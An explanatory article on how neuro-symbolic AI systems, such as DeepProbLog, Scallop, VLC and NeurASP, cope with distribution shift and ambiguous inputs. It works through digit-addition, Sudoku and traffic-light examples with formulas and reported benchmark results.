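# Robustness of neuro-symbolic systems to distribution shift and ambiguous inputs

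## What neuro-symbolic systems are and what can change in their inputs

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit symbolic knowledge such as logical rules, constraints or small programs. Research in this area goes back at least to the early 1990s and has produced many designs. A common design for prediction tasks is the neuro-symbolic predictor, which has two parts. A neural network, called the concept extractor, turns a raw input such as an image into probabilities for a set of concepts. Concepts are the discrete properties used in the rules, such as the value of a digit or the presence of a pedestrian. An inference step then applies the knowledge (K) to produce an answer.

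People build neuro-symbolic systems partly to get answers that respect safety requirements and explanations that a person can follow. They also hope the systems will be more robust. A neural network often does worse on data unlike its training data (out-of-distribution) than on data like it (in-distribution), whereas a hand-written rule does not depend on the training data. Whether the rules make the system more robust depends on how they interact with the network, which is easiest to see in a small example.

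### Adding two handwritten digits

The usual small example comes from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018). The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and the label is the sum of the two digits, so images of a 3 and a 5 have the label 8. The training data contain no labels for the individual digits. The concepts are the two digit values, and K is one line of logic that defines the answer as their sum. An ordinary network has to classify each pair of images into one of 19 classes, the sums from 0 to 18, so it has to learn the arithmetic as well as how to recognize the digits.

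The extractor rarely gives one digit all the probability, so the inference step has to work with uncertain readings. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the general formula for the probability of an answer y to an input x:

$$p(y \mid x; K) = \frac{1}{Z_x} \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \models K\}\; p(c \mid x)$$

Here c runs over all combinations of concepts. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if c and y satisfy K and 0 otherwise. The extractor gives each combination the probability p(c | x), and Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the addition task every pair of digits has exactly one sum, so Z is 1 and the formula simply adds up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that give y.

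Suppose the only digits are 0, 1 and 2. The extractor gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for the first image and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. If the extractor reads the two images independently, the probability of each of the nine possible pairs is the product of its two digits' probabilities.

| Sum | Digit pairs that give it | Probability of the sum | Likeliest pair alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
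| 0 | (0,0) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0,1), (1,0) | 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | (2,0), (0,2), (1,1) | 0.24 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 3 | (2,1), (1,2) | 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | (2,2) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The most likely digits are 0 and 0, but the most likely sum is 2, because three different pairs of digits add up to 2. The most likely concepts therefore may not produce the most likely answer.

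Training uses the same sum. If the label is 2, gradient descent adjusts the network to raise the total probability of the three pairs in that row. The label does not determine which of the three is right, so the network can learn reasoning shortcuts, in which the concepts acquire wrong meanings that still produce correct answers on the training data.

DeepProbLog, the system of Manhaeve and colleagues, computes the sum exactly. It extends ProbLog, a probabilistic version of the logic programming language Prolog, with "neural predicates", statements whose probabilities come from a network's output. For each query, the system collects the relevant rule instances and rewrites them as one logical formula. It then compiles the formula into a decision diagram, a compact graph of "and" and "or" nodes, and evaluates the diagram from the leaves upward, multiplying at the "and" nodes and adding at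 the "or" nodes. The same pass computes derivatives, so the error in the final sum can be used to train the network. DeepProbLog converged faster than an ordinary convolutional network and reached higher accuracy. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) attributes this to the ordinary network having to deal with 100 combinations of digits, while the neural predicate deals with only 10 digits.

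Computing exact probabilities quickly becomes impractical because the number of concept combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Scallop (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore keeps only the k most likely proofs of each answer. A proof is a minimal set of facts from which the answer follows, such as one combination of digits in the addition task. The last column of the table corresponds to k = 1, where the most probable sum is 0 instead of 2. With k = 2, the sum 2 reaches 0.29 but is still not the most probable, and recovering the exact result takes k = 3. The error in an answer's probability is at most the total probability of the proofs that Scallop drops, so the method works well when the extractor concentrates its probability on a few readings and less well when the probability is spread over many.

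On real MNIST digits, k hardly matters for sums of two digits, where an answer has at most 10 proofs. Huang and colleagues measured 97.46% accuracy with k = 1, against 96.82% for DeepProbLog. For sums of four digits, an answer can have up to 670 proofs, and accuracy rose from 47.11% with k = 1 to 95.47% with k = 3. They give no DeepProbLog figure for that task. A larger k slows computation, with a sum of three digits taking 0.05 seconds at k = 1 and 6.15 seconds at k = 15. Li, Huang and Naik (2023), in a later paper also called *Scallop*, recommend starting with k = 3.

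Adding two digits is too easy a task to show how much DeepProbLog and Scallop differ in speed. In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) measured 3.24 milliseconds per test example for DeepProbLog and 2.35 for Scallop on this task, but 364 and 23 on a simple task of answering questions about images. Some problems also have structure that makes exact computation fast. Two numbers of N digits allow 10^(2N) combinations of digits, but the method in *DeepProofLog* (2025) adds them column by column and passes only a probability distribution over the carry to the next column.

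### Where the rules act

DeepProbLog and Scallop apply the rules in a final output layer, which takes in the extractor's probabilities during both training and use. If no combination of concepts supports an answer under the rules K, that answer gets a probability of exactly zero.

A second option is to put the rules only into the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. Oneto, Navarin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, write the pattern as

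$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_k \phi_k(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters, φ measures how badly the predictions violate constraint k, and λ sets the price of violations. (Semantic loss, a penalty on the probability that the network assigns to inadmissible combinations, is the best-known case.) Once training ends, the network answers alone and K plays no further part. Marconato and colleagues note that even a network with zero semantic loss on its training data may break the rules on test data or on out-of-distribution data.

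The rules can also be placed in a separate solver or program that runs on the network's output at prediction time. DomiKnowS, the third framework in the comparison by Sinha and colleagues, can pass the network's scores to an integer-programming solver, which looks for the best-scoring assignment that violates no constraint. For the addition task, the constraints require one digit per image, one sum per pair, and digits that add up to that sum. Repair, which replaces a prediction that breaks the rules with the nearest one that satisfies them, also happens at this stage. The solver does not have to be differentiable, so people can use existing optimisation software without modifying it.

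When the extractor puts all its probability on one combination of concepts, the architectures that Marconato and colleagues compare all give the answer that follows logically from those concepts. Their answers can differ when the concepts are uncertain. In the worked example, a program that receives only the most likely digit for each image gets 0 and 0 and returns 0, while the output layer returns 2, even though both use the same rule of addition. This matters for robustness because uncertain readings are most likely with unfamiliar inputs.

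How strict a rule is and where it sits in the system are separate choices. A constraint rules out some combinations of concepts or outputs. It is hard if the system never violates it and soft if the system can violate it at a penalty. Oneto and colleagues observe that practitioners often prefer soft rules, with weights or degrees of truth, because real data contain noise and exceptions. Scallop, for example, lets a programmer attach a probability to a rule. In Li and colleagues' kinship example, a grandmother's daughter is one's mother with 90% confidence, because she could instead be an aunt.

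The two choices interact. A rule that acts only through the loss is soft on new inputs, meaning the system can break it, however heavily violations were penalized in training. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it, and ties guarantees to enforcement. Enforcement guarantees that the output obeys the rule, but not that the output is correct. If the extractor misreads a 3 as an 8 and correctly reads the next digit as a 5, the system returns the wrong sum, 13, which still obeys K.

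### Four kinds of change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. The term covers changes that place quite different demands on the two parts of a predictor.

The most familiar change is one of appearance. Sagel, Sahu and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge as Invariance*, retell a standard example: a network that learns to tell cows from camels in ordinary photographs will probably associate cows with green grass and camels with sand, and a cow on a beach then causes trouble. In the addition task the counterpart is a new writer, a thicker pen or a bad scan. The right answer for any given image stays what it was, and only the mix of images changes. This is covariate shift, and in symbols it means

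$$p_{\text{source}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)$$

with "source" for the training conditions and "target" for the conditions of use. K is as true as before, and the whole burden falls on the extractor.

Inputs can also contain more objects than the training data did, or familiar objects in new combinations. A system trained on single digits may have to add three-digit numbers, or a 7 may appear next to a 9 although no training pair had the two together. Each digit looks the same as before, so an extractor that handles one image at a time has nothing new to do, but the symbolic part has to handle the larger structure. Li and colleagues describe a maze game in which a network classifies each cell of a 5 × 5 grid and the system searches for a path free of enemies. A recursive rule defines a path as either a first step or a path plus one more step. They argue that the recursion lets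 the trained system handle grids of any size. The path rule does not refer to the grid's size, but another line of their program does, and someone would have to edit that line for a different size.

In a third kind of change, the images stay the same but the correct answers differ. Marconato and colleagues use a self-driving car whose K requires it to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A second task adds an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. Given the same image of a red light, the car had to stop in the first task but may proceed in the second, so this is not covariate shift. Explicit rules help here because a person can rewrite K and keep the extractor. If the old rule acted only through the training loss, changing it means retraining the network, because the rule is stored in its weights. Even with explicit rules, if nobody notices that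 the rule has changed, the system keeps enforcing an outdated K.

In a deliberate attack, unlike the other cases, an adversary chooses the change. The attacker might alter a few pixels so that the image still looks like a 3 to a person but the network classifies it as an 8. Attackers search for the most damaging input, which chance variation in handwriting seldom produces. In the addition task, one misread digit is enough to make the sum wrong, because the rule adds the digits as the network classified them.

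Real cases mix these categories. A bank that starts scanning cheques from another country may encounter new handwriting, longer amounts and a different decimal separator.

### Ambiguity and error

An ambiguous input supports more than one reading of its concepts. A hastily written digit may pass for a 0 or a 2, and two careful people might disagree about it. The first image in the worked example could be such a digit, with probability 0.5 for 0 and 0.4 for 2. The formula carries this uncertainty through to the answer, where 0 and 2 have nearly equal probabilities of 0.30 and 0.32. Anyone reading these numbers can tell that the system has not settled the question.

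In an error, by contrast, one reading is right but the extractor puts most of its probability on another. Suppose the first image shows a clear 0 in an unfamiliar style, and the extractor gives 0.98 to the digit 2 and 0.01 to each of the others. If the second image is the same as before and its true digit is also 0, the sum 2 gets a probability of 0.592 and the correct sum, 0, gets 0.006. The rule is applied correctly, but to a misread digit. A rule can expose a misreading only if the misreading leads to a contradiction, and none can arise here because every pair of digits has a sum, so K excludes no pair.

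The extractor's probabilities alone cannot distinguish an ambiguous image from a clear one that lies far from the training data, since either may produce an even split. A network can also assign 0.98 to one reading of an image that people find undecidable. Ambiguity is a property of the input, and the model's confidence may not reflect it. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that is well calibrated on the training distribution may not remain so after a shift.

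### The expectation and its condition

The argument for explicit rules under distribution shift is that the indicator in the formula depends only on K. It was not fitted to training images, so a change in the images cannot degrade it, and 3 + 5 is 8 in any handwriting. Marra and colleagues hypothesize that explicit rules, relations and reusable components could help systems handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar elements. They call for tests of how the benefit depends on whether the encoded knowledge is still valid in the new setting.

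Validity is the weak point in practice. Oneto and colleagues warn that many neuro-symbolic systems assume their constraints hold everywhere, while real environments change. Valid rules are also not enough, because the other factor in the formula, p(c | x), comes from a neural network trained on the old data. The network's concept predictions must stay correct, and each concept must have the meaning intended in K. Marconato and colleagues use the car example to show how this can fail. Suppose the car's "red light" concept responds to pedestrians as well as to red lights. Under the first set of rules, the car still stops whenever it should. Under the second, when it meets a pedestrian during an emergency, it detects a red light and no pedestrian, so a correct rule makes it drive on.

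## Applying fixed rules to unfamiliar inputs

Suppose the rules are right, the concepts have the meanings intended in K, and only the inputs change. A designer can write a rule down and have the system execute it, or train a network on examples until its answers agree with the rule. The two methods may give the same answers on the training distribution, but their answers can differ outside it.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain this with the geometry of neural networks. A network with the common ReLU activation divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. If it trains on points from the curve x², it approximates the curve with short straight pieces, and beyond the last training point it continues in a straight line while the curve bends away. A program that squares x doesn't have this limit. Rocha and colleagues argue that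 an answer is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to produce it, which in a neuro-symbolic predictor includes the extractor.

They also claim that a model generalises beyond its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process behind the data. This is hard to test because one can say of any network that generalises that it has found the right structure. Experiments that hold a rule fixed and change the inputs are easier to judge.

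### Naming the concepts and running the rule

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) reports such experiments with vision-language models (VLMs), networks that take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. The paper's system, VLC, uses a VLM as the concept extractor and a compiled rule as the inference step. Suppose an image shows two rows of handwritten digits, 640 above 280, and the task is to add the two numbers.

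The VLM receives the image, five worked examples and a prompt that asks only which two numbers the image shows. It replies "640, 280". Ordinary code extracts the numbers and converts them to binary, giving 1010000000 and 0100011000. These bits enter a Boolean circuit, a graph of "and", "or" and "not" operations, which outputs 1110011000 (920 in decimal).

No training data go into the circuit. A compiler builds it once per task from the symbolic rule, which for addition is the school method of adding column by column, in binary:

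$$x_i = a_i \oplus b_i, \qquad s_i = x_i \oplus c_i, \qquad c_{i+1} = (a_i \wedge b_i) \vee (x_i \wedge c_i)$$

Here a and b are the two bits in column i, c is the carry into that column and s is the sum bit for that column. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The symbols ∧ and ∨ stand for "and" and "or".

The circuit format matters little. For one of their tasks, Chen and colleagues replaced the circuit with a short Python program and got nearly identical accuracy. VLC is also simpler than DeepProbLog because it passes on only one reading of the image and discards the probabilities of the others. Someone must supply the rule in symbolic form, since deriving one from a text is a separate problem.

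### Results with more objects

Chen and colleagues used three rules. In the addition task, the system must add two numbers. In the XOR task, it must compute the XOR of a row of handwritten 0s and 1s, which is 1 if the row has an odd number of 1s. In the shape-colour task, it must decide whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. For each rule, they generated images with three, five and seven objects, or that many digits per number in the addition task. They trained only on the three-object images, so the five- and seven-object images are a covariate shift.

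They compared VLC with four alternatives. The simplest was the same VLM, a Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters, answering directly. The second was this model fine-tuned end to end on images and final answers. In Prism, the VLM reports the concepts and a language model applies the rule. In ViperGPT, a language model (here GPT-4o) writes a program that calls other pretrained models, such as an object detector. The table gives task accuracy in percent.

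| Task | Objects | Direct answer | Fine-tuned end to end | Prism | ViperGPT | VLC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 3 | 27.0 | 79.7 | 50.2 | 19.7 | 54.6 |
| Addition | 5 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 46.2 | 1.9 | 57.8 |
| Addition | 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 52.1 |
| XOR | 3 | 71.7 | 99.8 | 51.1 | 85.7 | 97.4 |
| XOR | 5 | 49.5 | 46.6 | 50.2 | 45.4 | 72.8 |
| XOR | 7 | 50.1 | 52.0 | 50.5 | 42.7 | 60.3 |
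| Shape-colour | 3 | 65.1 | 100.0 | 58.3 | 96.6 | 96.0 |
| Shape-colour | 5 | 62.1 | 64.3 | 55.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Shape-colour | 7 | 66.6 | 57.8 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 92.2 |

End-to-end fine-tuning scores highest in all three in-distribution comparisons. The fine-tuned model is also the fastest, taking 40 seconds on the three-digit addition test set, compared with 202 for VLC and 2,106 for ViperGPT. With more objects, its accuracy falls to 2.5% on five-digit addition and to chance on XOR. VLC scores highest in five of the six shifted cases, and ViperGPT leads by about one point in the sixth, five shapes. Even so, VLC reaches only 60% on seven-digit XOR, where guessing gives 50%.

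Prism and VLC recognise the concepts equally well, so the gap between them comes from how they apply the rule. On three-digit XOR, Prism's language model does little better than guessing, although the digits it receives are nearly always right. Its prompt allowed only the answer, so the model could not work through the digits in writing, and the comparison probably understates what a language model can do with a rule. Expressing the rule as explicit code, as ViperGPT does, does not guarantee correct answers either. GPT-4o wrote correct programs for all three tasks, but on addition the object detector failed to find the individual digits. When Chen and colleagues used a weaker model, CodeLlama-13B, its programs for addition and shape-colour were wrong.

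Larger models did little to improve accuracy on XOR. When the VLM answered the five-digit version directly, its accuracy stayed near 50% even as Chen and colleagues increased its size to 32 billion parameters. Adding 29 billion parameters to Prism's language model raised accuracy by two points. These are small open models, so the results do not show what the largest systems can do.

Whether end-to-end fine-tuning fails also depends on the network and the rule. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with another VLM, InternVL3.5-8B. After fine-tuning on three shapes, this model scored 95.3% on five and 97.7% on seven, close to VLC's 97.8% and 98.0%, but it stayed near 50% on XOR. One plausible reason is that the shape-colour rule compares pairs of objects, and a larger image contains more pairs of the same kind, whereas every digit added to an XOR problem can flip the answer. VLC did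 much better with InternVL, reaching 78.7% on seven-digit addition, because the rule received more accurate readings.

Other learned systems also transfer to larger inputs, especially when they repeat one small operation everywhere. Marra and colleagues cite Neural Logic Machines, which generalised from small training instances to larger ones in sorting and graph reasoning. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained a grid of identical cells that each update based on their immediate neighbours. The grid, which has about 10,000 parameters, solved every 201 × 201 test maze, though these were far larger than its training mazes. An earlier recurrent network solved 74%. Sudoku is harder to scale this way. The recurrent model in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), trained on the usual 9 × 9 grids, solved 95.5% of 4 × 4 puzzles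 but none of the 16 × 16 or 25 × 25 ones. Adapting a hand-written rule set to a larger grid requires changing only a number, though the search for a solution then takes longer.

### How misreadings reach the answer

VLC's 60% on seven-digit XOR looks like a failure of reasoning, but simple arithmetic accounts for it. Suppose the extractor misreads each binary digit independently with probability e. It then reads all n digits correctly with probability

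$$(1-e)^n$$

XOR can come out right even when some readings are wrong, because two misreadings cancel. To find how often, score each correct reading as +1 and each misreading as −1. The answer is right when the number of misreadings is even, which is when the product of the scores is +1. Each score averages (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e, and for independent readings the average of the product is (1 − 2e)^n. A quantity that equals +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise averages 2p − 1, so

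$$P(\text{XOR correct}) = \frac{1 + (1-2e)^n}{2}$$

With an error rate of e = 0.05 per digit and n = 7 digits, the probability of reading every digit correctly is about 0.70, and the probability of a correct XOR is about 0.74. With 20 digits, these probabilities fall to 0.36 and 0.56. An extractor that is 95% reliable on single digits therefore does little better than chance on a 20-digit XOR, even though the rule is exact.

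Chen and colleagues report that VLC read all seven digits correctly in 48.8% of the images. If misreadings are independent, this implies an error rate of about 9.8% per digit, which would give 61% correct answers. VLC scored 60.3%, and about 12 of those percentage points come from images in which misreadings cancelled out.

How far task accuracy exceeds concept accuracy depends on the rule. When the rule is to add digits, misreadings almost never cancel out, so VLC's share of correct sums is within a fraction of a point of its share of perfectly read images. Under the shape-colour rule, misreadings often leave the answer unchanged. VLC read all seven objects correctly in 62.4% of images but answered 92.2% correctly, since one mismatched pair makes the answer "false" whatever the other objects are. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the system reads its inputs well.

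Treating digit misreadings as independent is only an approximation. VLC read all six digits (two three-digit numbers) correctly in 54.5% of the addition images. If misreadings were independent, it would read all the digits correctly in about 24% of images with fourteen digits, but it did so in 52.1%. Many failures therefore probably affect a whole image rather than single digits.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the circuit adds errors by giving it the true concept labels and then flipping them at random at increasing rates. It answered every question correctly with the true labels, and its accuracy fell as the flips became more frequent.

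### Training the extractor

If reading the images is the bottleneck, training the VLM on concepts instead of answers should help. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on three-object images with a label for every object, then used it in VLC. In-distribution accuracy on addition rose from 54.6% to 86.5%, compared with 79.7% for end-to-end fine-tuning, and accuracy on the other two tasks reached 99.8% and 100%. End-to-end training therefore loses its in-distribution advantage when VLC has concept labels. However, someone has to provide these labels, and they contain more information than the final answers used in end-to-end training.

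Part of the benefit carries over to larger images. With seven objects, VLC's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 83.8% on XOR and from 92.2% to 97.4% on the shape-colour task. On seven-digit addition, it rose only from 52.1% to 53.1%. If we again assume that digit errors are independent, the fine-tuned VLM misreads about 2.4% of digits in two three-digit numbers and 4.4% in two seven-digit numbers.

A longer input can also be a problem for the extractor. DeepProbLog's extractor receives each digit as a separate image, but VLC's has to find and read all the digits in one picture, and a picture with more digits than those used in training is itself an unfamiliar input.

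Chen and colleagues also changed the objects' appearance while keeping their number at three. Executing the rule matters less in this test because a fine-tuned network does not have to extend what it has learned to a larger problem. When they coloured the digits red or rotated them by 10 degrees, the end-to-end model still scored above 99% on XOR. On addition with rotated digits, it scored 63.6%, compared with 39.4% for VLC with an untrained extractor and 72.5% for VLC with the concept-trained extractor. Accuracy fell for both approaches on shapes absent from the training images, to 72.9% for the end-to-end model and 80.6% for the concept-trained VLC.

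Traffic scenes were far harder. Chen and colleagues used SDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as a green light or an obstacle, and rules that determine which of four driving actions are safe. The pretrained VLM did not get all 21 concepts right in any image. Concept fine-tuning raised the share of images with every concept correct to 37.3% on familiar combinations of actions and 31.9% on new ones. This made VLC the most accurate system in the comparison, but the circuit still received at least one wrong concept for most images.

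### Sudoku with fewer given digits

Sudoku puzzles can become harder without any change in the rules or in how the digits look. Each row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain the digits 1 to 9 once, however many digits are given at the start. With fewer starting digits, a solver has to make longer chains of deductions. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) measures the length of these chains by counting the rounds a simple solver needs if it fills in every forced cell in each round. The study's neural network took more update steps on puzzles that needed more rounds, with a correlation of 0.85.

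*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) compares networks trained on Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 givens and tested on puzzles with 17 to 34. The ranges overlap slightly, and according to *C-voting* (2026), the puzzles come from two different collections. A board counts as correct only if every cell is right.

| System | Familiar puzzles (%) | Fewer givens (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SATNet | 98.3 | 3.2 |
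| Transformer | 98.6 | 5.2 |
| Recurrent Relational Network (RRN) | 99.8 | 28.6 |
| IRED | 99.4 | 62.1 |
| AKOrN | 100.0 | 89.5 |

SATNet's drop in accuracy is the most instructive because SATNet has a logical component, a layer that solves a continuous approximation of a logical satisfiability problem. The layer learns its constraints from solved puzzles. *SATNet* (2019) reports that the system also solved 98.3% of held-out puzzles when the positions of the cells were scrambled, and cites this as evidence that it "truly learns the rules of the game". That is doubtful, because what SATNet learned agrees with the rules when about 35 cells are known but solves only 3.2% of puzzles when 25 are.

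AKOrN represents the cells as oscillators that influence one another until they settle into a pattern. It needs a lot of computation to do well on the harder puzzles. Running it for longer at test time raised its accuracy on them from 17% to 52%. Starting it from 4,096 random states per puzzle and keeping the result with the lowest "energy", a quantity that tends to be low for correct boards, raised it further to 89.5%.

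AKOrN no longer holds the record on this test. The cellular automaton of Etcheverry and colleagues solves 66.1% of the harder puzzles in one run, and 98.5% when the run with the highest network confidence is chosen from 2,048. A different version, which had to read the puzzles from pixels, solved 87.8% of easy boards and 18.9% of hard ones. Networks can also solve sparse puzzles if they train on them. The recursive network in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* reaches 99.3% on boards with 17 to 34 givens after training on the same kind of board.

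A system can also learn the rules and still execute them exactly. In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025), a small network learns from solved grids which pairs of values conflict, and a conventional solver then searches for a grid without conflicts. The system solved all 1,000 of the hardest test puzzles, each with 17 givens. Its training collection included sparse puzzles, so this is a weaker test of distribution shift than AKOrN's. The result still suggests that exact execution matters more than whether a person wrote the rules.

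NeurASP (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) has both hand-written rules and an exact solver. Given an image of a Sudoku board, its neural network assigns each of the 81 cells a probability for each digit and for "empty". A solver for answer set programming, a form of logic programming, then completes the grid. The rules can also help correct misreadings. For example, if the most likely reading has two 4s in one row, the system can switch to a less likely one that avoids the contradiction. The table gives the percentage of boards read without a mistake.

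| Labelled boards in training | Network alone | With the row, column and box rules | Also requiring that a solution exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 15 | 49 | 71 |
| 19 | 72 | 90 | 95 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 15 training boards, a 15% success rate on whole boards corresponds to an error rate of only about 2.3% per cell if errors are independent. The rules then correct more than half of all boards. They could not correct errors this way in digit addition, where K excludes no pair of digits. Explicit rules also make variants of the puzzle easy to handle. For a version in which cells a knight's move apart cannot hold the same digit, Yang and colleagues added one rule and kept the trained network.

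### Does certification need a symbolic part?

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use these Sudoku results to argue for symbolic components wherever people can state hard constraints, checking an answer is much cheaper than finding one, and violations are costly. They call a system certified only if every output passes a symbolic check before it reaches the user. In their design a network f proposes an answer, and a solver g takes over if the proposal fails the check:

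$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } f(x) \text{ satisfies } K \\ g(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The design also lets the network revise a failed proposal before the solver takes over. The guarantee holds because every answer has either passed the check or come from a solver that respects K. Unlike output repair, the design does not require the final answer to be close to the network's proposal.

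When a Sudoku puzzle is supplied as text and has one solution, any complete grid that obeys the rules and keeps the given digits is correct. A system that reads the puzzle from an image may misread it and return a valid solution to a different puzzle. NeurASP, trained on 15 boards, solved 71% of the test puzzles. Its solver accepts only grids that obey the rules, so any grid it returned for the other 29% was a valid solution to a misread board. If the network misses a given digit altogether, several grids may fit the remaining digits, and the solver would accept all of them.

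Kong and colleagues qualify NeurASP's 100% constraint satisfaction with the phrase "given perceived inputs". But their chart of performance under shift shows NeurASP's zero violations next to the error rates of networks that received the digits as text. Yang and colleagues tested NeurASP on boards drawn by the same program as its training boards, so their 100% result doesn't measure performance on photographs or handwriting.

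The comparison of training data has a similar problem. Kong and colleagues compare NeurASP's 25 examples with the 216,000 used by RRN, the relational network in the table of Sudoku results. They write that RRN has to learn both the visual representation and the rules, but Yang and colleagues point out that RRN takes its puzzles as text. NeurASP therefore used its 25 boards to learn to read printed digits, while RRN used its 216,000 to learn to solve Sudoku. With text input, a solver with hand-written rules needs no examples at all. Kong and colleagues reply that the comparison is meant to show this difference, because writing down the rules turns a reasoning problem into a reading problem. That is a good reason to write down rules when they are known, but the ratio of 216,000 to 25 does not measure how efficiently either system learns.

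They also say that a purely neural system would prove them wrong if it violated the constraints in fewer than 1% of cases on a preregistered out-of-distribution benchmark, without calling a solver or checker when answering and without having the constraints built into its architecture. When they wrote, their strongest neural example was AKOrN, which got 10.5% of boards wrong, and they claimed that more computation at test time could not remove the remaining errors. Etcheverry and colleagues have since reduced the failure rate on the same kind of test to 1.5%, just above the threshold.

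Whether anyone has met the criterion depends on which shifts count. The neural solver in *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) trained on a very hard collection, Sudoku-Extreme, and solved all but one puzzle in a collection it had never seen. Those puzzles were easier than its training data. This is hardly the shift Kong and colleagues have in mind, though their wording does not exclude it. The perfect score on large mazes would also qualify on accuracy, but the maze design builds part of the rule into the architecture by stopping information from passing through walls. Finding a path through a maze is also not much harder than checking one.

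Their argument about individual answers is stronger. A network that is right 98.5% of the time does not identify which of its answers are wrong. Low energy in AKOrN or high confidence in the cellular automaton indicates that a board is more likely to be correct, which helps in choosing among candidates but does not prove that the chosen board is correct. More computation also has diminishing returns. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026), a network solved 90.9% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles after 1,872 layer evaluations and 92.7% after 24,960. Checking a finished grid against the rules takes less than a microsecond and establishes whether it is correct, whether or not the solver is neural.

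Kong and colleagues put neural inference at about 10 milliseconds and a fast conventional solver at about 42 microseconds on the hardest Sudoku puzzles. The "fast neural path" in their design is therefore slower than its fallback, which weakens the case for having a network propose Sudoku answers at all. A neural proposer can save time on problems where exact solving is slow, and a network is still necessary to read a puzzle from an image.

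General-purpose language models can work with or without a solver. Kong and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 33% of the Sudoku-Bench challenge set without one. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) lists scores of 0% on Sudoku-Extreme, taken from earlier papers, for every large reasoning model it includes, among them DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have replaced both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, so these scores are poor evidence of what current frontier models can do without a solver.

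With tools, the same kind of model can write a program that passes the puzzle to a solver. Kong and colleagues accept this as a form of symbolic integration, and Marra and colleagues note that solvers and proof checkers already extend what frontier models can do. Kong and colleagues report no Sudoku score for this setup, but they describe how it can fail. The model may answer without calling the solver, or override the solver's result. A mandatory check on the output catches either mistake if the answer breaks a rule. The model may also translate the puzzle incorrectly, and if the check uses the same translation, it will accept a correct solution to the mistranslated puzzle.

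## Enforcing constraints in training and at the output

The rule of addition computes an answer from the concepts, but many rules only exclude combinations, such as the same digit appearing twice in a Sudoku row.

A traffic light illustrates how such a rule acts in the training loss, an output layer and a solver. A car's network gives separate probabilities for red, amber and green, and K requires exactly one to be on. For one image, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1. Accepting every colour above 0.5 gives "red and amber", which breaks the rule. If the three probabilities are independent, multiplying them gives the probability of each combination.

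| Output | Calculation | Network's probability | Probability given K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red only | 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.53 |
| Amber only | 0.4 × 0.55 × 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.43 |
| Green only | 0.4 × 0.45 × 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.04 |
| Red and amber | 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.9 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Other four combinations | | 0.244 | 0 |

The valid outputs together have a probability of 0.459. Dividing each of them by 0.459 gives the last column, the probabilities conditional on K.

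### Penalising violations during training

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define semantic loss, up to a constant factor, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy K:

$$L(K, p) = -\log \sum_{y \models K} \;\prod_{i:\, y_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, y_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

Here p_i is the network's probability for label i, and the sum runs over the valid outputs. For the traffic light, the loss is −ln 0.459 = 0.779. The loss falls to zero when the network puts all its probability on valid outputs, no matter which ones.

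The gradient shows what the loss does to the network. If z_i is the raw score that a sigmoid function turns into p_i, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - P(y_i = 1 \mid K)$$

Gradient descent therefore pushes each probability towards its value in the last column of the table. Red first falls from 0.6 towards 0.53, amber from 0.55 towards 0.43 and green from 0.1 towards 0.04. Because amber's score falls fastest, red soon becomes clearly the most probable valid output and starts to rise. After many steps on this image alone, red would be close to 1. The loss does not depend on the true colour, so if the light was amber, training on it would make the network confidently wrong unless labelled examples of similar lights corrected the error.

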